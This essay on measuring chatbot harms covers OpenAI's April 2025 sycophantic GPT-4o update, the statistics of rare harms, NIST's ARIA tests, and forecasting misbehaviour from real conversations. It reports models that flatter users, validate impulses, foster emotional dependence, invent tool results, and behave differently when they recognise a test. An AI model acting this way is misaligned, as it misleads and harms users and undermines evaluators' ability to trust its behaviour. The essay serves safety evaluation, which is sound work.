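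How often a chatbot misbehaves depends on what people ask it. If a chatbot encourages delusions in 5% of conversations with delusional users and never otherwise, a test made up entirely of conversations with delusional users will find a failure rate of 5%. If one in 1,000 real conversations involves a delusional user, the failure rate in deployment is 1 in 20,000. A company needs the first figure to reduce the failures and the second to work out how many people they affect.

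Supporting a claim that harm will stay below some level requires combining many kinds of evidence. Other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. That document covers the training of advanced models, and a safety case for a chatbot's effects on people would also have to predict what its users will do.

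### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on prepared prompts, had generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour felt "slightly off". None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process.

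The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the impressions of a few experts. It relied on the numbers, mainly because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test had much of what laboratory studies lack, since real users tried the real product for their own purposes. But OpenAI judged the update by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it, none of which measures whether flattery harms them. A larger test with the same measures would only have made the company more confident in a wrong conclusion.

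The test also wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on a test of their approval, whether or not it has become more helpful.

Time was another problem. In its first explanation, reposted on its user forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone may give a high rating to an answer that calls quitting their job a brilliant idea, then run out of money months later.

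In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so this case doesn't show that companies should simply trust their expert testers. If the testers felt uneasy about every second update, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. A company could measure how reliable its testers' judgments are by recording their predictions before each release and checking them afterwards.

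Monitoring after the release revealed the problem faster. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain models early. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from new tests for emotional reliance and mental health.

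OpenAI also describes a safer way to use signs of users' mood, as a means of finding conversations to examine rather than as a training target. AI models search past conversations for places where a user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. This could catch a chatbot that upsets people, but probably not one that pleases them while giving bad advice.

### What a study that finds no harm can rule out

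Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 10,000 each week. A one-week study of 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including no cases.

0.9999^1,000 = 0.905

In a product with 1.2 billion weekly users, the same harm would affect 120,000 people a week.

If a study of n people finds no cases of harm, the upper limit on the true rate is approximately 3/n at 95% confidence. With a true rate of p, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is approximately 3/n. At any higher rate, the study would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

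| People studied, with no cases found | Upper limit on the weekly rate | Upper limit on cases per week among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3.6 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |

The formula assumes that the participants resemble the users and that the researchers notice every case. If their questionnaire detects only half the cases, the upper limit doubles. If they excluded people with a history of mental illness, as careful researchers might, the result provides almost no information about the people at greatest risk.

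How much a longer study helps depends on how the risk is spread across people. If everyone faces the same small risk each week, following 1,000 people for eight weeks instead of one cuts the chance of missing the harm from 90% to 45%. If the harm keeps falling on the same few vulnerable people, the extra weeks add little, because the study probably didn't recruit any of them.

Finding a case also doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. Suppose 15 people in 10,000 would have a mental health crisis in a given week anyway, and the chatbot raises this to 16. A randomised experiment would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No laboratory study is that large, and even a company with a billion users would need a reliable way to count crises.

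Recruiting people at high risk makes the problem more manageable. If all the harm falls on 1% of users, their risk is 1 in 100 each week, and a one-week study of 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one case. But researchers have to know in advance who is at risk, and they can't ethically expose those people to a chatbot they expect to be harmful. They could instead follow people who already use one, with clinicians available to step in.

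### NIST's three levels of testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing for the same application. Model testing uses a fixed set of prompts to check whether the application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they might in everyday life.

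*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a TV series without spoiling the plot, plan meals around dietary needs, or plan travel. The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious problems. A plot spoiler, for example, stood in for private or dangerous information.

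The table shows results for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST (2025) warns against comparing the applications with each other. Comparing tests of the same application is more useful. The travel planner and the TV guide looked safest in model testing, and the meal planner looked riskiest.

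The prompts may explain the meal planner's result. All eight asked about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with added requirements such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a preference for raw food. People in the field tests chose which meals to plan, and their requests were probably easier. A fixed test can therefore make a product look more or less dangerous than it is with ordinary users, depending on how hard the prompts are.

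The field-testing scores also include users' opinions, which model testing can't provide, but these don't account for the meal planner's gap. On the five questions that trained annotators answered about both kinds of conversation, the meal planner averaged 6.3 in model testing and 2.8 in field testing.

Despite the name, the field tests were close to a laboratory study. NIST told people to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal, then asked how likely they would be to cook it. NIST itself describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions". Even the annotators sometimes struggled to tell whether an application had broken a rule. In 964 uncalibrated assessments, they recorded 185 violations and 445 non-violations, and said in 111 that they couldn't determine it. (An earlier answer had ruled out a determination in the rest.)

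GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out that ARIA is not a certification programme. The pilot is most useful as a warning that the problems a developer finds can depend on the type of test.

### Tests built from real conversations

A company can test a new model on conversations its users have already had instead of writing test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and later check the forecast against real use.

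They compared this method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The new method predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they produced no failures and so predicted no change.

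The forecasts were less accurate for the behaviours most relevant to vulnerable users. The researchers finalised them after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at how it behaved in use. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
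| Giving unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Lying about tools, such as inventing results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The method correctly predicted that the model would lie about tools roughly three times as often as its predecessor. But the true rate of emotional dependence was three times the forecast. For all three mental health behaviours, assuming no change from the predecessor would have been slightly more accurate than the method's forecasts. Delusions and self-harm are rare enough that chance could explain the errors in those two forecasts.

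Averaged over all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. But they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a company most needs to know about. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test software and the live product, rather than from changes in what users asked, so OpenAI may be able to reduce them.

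Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as human participants may when they know that researchers are watching. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify conversations, it labelled about 99–100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

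However, the method tests a model's replies, not their effects on people. It keeps the user's earlier messages fixed, even though a new model might have led the user to write something else. This could matter a great deal for emotional dependence, which may build up over many conversations. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their early forecasts, but a few simulated turns can't reproduce months of use.

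Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Similarly, a study of 1,000 people usually misses a harm that affects 1 in 10,000.

Outside researchers can use the same method with public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried it with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within a factor of three of the rates in real use, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. They were much less accurate for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Overall, the forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to show that a new model is 30% safer than the last.

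OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, has one section on challenging prompts and another on representative ones. The first is useful for learning how the model behaves under pressure, and the second for learning how often it fails in ordinary use.

### How company frameworks treat persuasion and reliance

Large AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if a model has them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that other companies' frameworks had also left persuasion out.

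OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reflects the narrower scope. Under the Preparedness Framework, it reports on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI is now rewriting that framework, but for cybersecurity reasons, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, does cover persuasion. It lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a systemic risk. But it describes the approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no capability levels for it, although it sets them for the other risks. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing models beforehand.

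Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and thereby cause severe harm. Before a model's first release, Google tests how close it is to this threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, Google has to write a safety case before releasing the model to the public, and may revise that case based on later monitoring. These tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, are based on the DeepMind experiments that King describes.

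OpenAI is right that the success of an influence campaign depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, which a test of the model can't show. But a company that monitors use of its model can see that an account is producing political messages without being able to tell whether they changed anyone's mind, and it might find a campaign only after the election. Google's experiments measure changes in belief directly, but can't show how many people would ever have the conversation. Monitoring and experiments would work better together.

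Emotional reliance has become a more routine part of testing. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI added it to its list of safety risks when it updated GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI says the test checks whether replies break its rules on unhealthy attachment. A chatbot could pass even if some users became dependent on it, because people can grow attached to a chatbot through replies that are individually harmless.

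Emotional reliance also fits poorly into frameworks designed for catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that left 120,000 people more isolated every week would cause a serious public health problem, but not through a single incident.

### Why laboratory tests are still useful

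The best argument for laboratory tests is that they can find a problem before it reaches the public. When OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, it couldn't undo any decisions people had already made on the model's advice. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to warm chatbots even as they found them less appealing. A company that runs such a trial before release can change the chatbot before many people become attached to it.

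Laboratory tests also help to establish causes. Random assignment can show whether an update made people more dependent, which usage data alone can't.

A laboratory result can sometimes serve as an upper bound on the effect in deployment. Assigned conversations have produced much larger political effects than covert persuasion in everyday use, so if a model barely changes anyone's mind in an assigned conversation, a single conversation at home will probably do no more. This reasoning works only when all the important differences between the laboratory and deployment make the laboratory effect larger. It fails for emotional dependence because real users may be lonelier than study participants and may keep talking to the model for years.

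Critics of relying on laboratory tests can point out that a test finds only the harms its designers thought of. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025, for example, covered many risks but not sycophancy. Tests can also lose their value once a release depends on them, because developers will adjust the model until it passes, perhaps without making it safer in other situations. Good results are easy to over-interpret, since finding no harm in 1,000 people is still consistent with harm to 3.6 million of 1.2 billion users.

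This suggests giving bad results more weight than good ones. A clear sign of harm in a well-run study is a reason to delay a release, even if the size of the effect in deployment is uncertain. If the same study finds no sign of harm, that justifies only a limited release in which the company keeps measuring.

### A worked release procedure

Suppose that a company with 20 million weekly users wants its assistant to remember past conversations. In any given week, about 10 users in 10,000 show signs of emotional dependence on the current version. The company has tested the memory feature on 1,000 volunteers for four weeks and found no serious problems. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

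The company should first write down the claim it needs to support, in a form that evidence could contradict. "The memory feature is safe" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that after eight weeks, the feature will not have raised the weekly rate of dependence from 10 to 15 or more in 10,000. The laboratory study can't establish this, because even if none of the volunteers became dependent, the upper limit on the estimated rate would be 30 in 10,000.

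Next, it should list the untested differences between the study and the release, and the likely direction of the error from each.

| Laboratory study | Release | Likely error in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded people with recent mental illness | Anyone can use it | Understates harm |
| Lasted four weeks | Use may continue for years | Understates harm |
| Paid people to chat every day | Most people chat less, a few far more | Overstates harm for most users, understates it for the heaviest |
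| Told people when access would end | No end date | May overstate attachment |
| Used short conversations | Some last for hundreds of messages | Understates harm |

Some errors make the study overstate harm and others make it understate harm, so the company can't treat the result as an upper bound on harm. Most of the errors that concern the people at greatest risk seem to make the study understate harm. The company should therefore start with a small release, even though the laboratory result was good.

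Before involving more people, the company can run the new version on a sample of past conversations. Simulated users can help find obvious faults, but their reactions aren't evidence of how attached real people will become. The company can then give the feature to 100,000 randomly chosen users for eight weeks and compare them with another 100,000 who don't have it. If the feature raises the weekly rate of people showing signs of dependence to 15 in 10,000, about 50 additional people in the trial will show signs in a given week, compared with 10,000 if the company had released it to everyone.

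Finally, the company should decide before the trial which measurement would make it withdraw the feature. For example, human reviewers who don't know which group a conversation came from might count the users in each group who show signs of dependence in the eighth week. The company would expect about 100 in the comparison group, and 150 in the group with the feature if the feature is just bad enough to be unacceptable.

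A difference of 50 is too high a threshold for withdrawing the feature. Chance moves the difference up or down by about 15, so a feature that really adds 50 cases would fall below the threshold about half the time. With a threshold of 25, the company would withdraw such a feature about 94% of the time and a harmless one about 4% of the time.

User ratings shouldn't override the trigger, since people may well give high ratings to an assistant they are becoming dependent on. The company should also agree in advance on what happens if expert testers dislike a version that scores well, so that it doesn't have to decide as a launch date approaches.

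If the feature passes, the company can release it more widely but leave the comparison group without it for another six months, because dependence may take longer than eight weeks to develop. The company can then use the same count, with a trigger recalculated for the number of people still in each group, to judge whether to reverse its decision.
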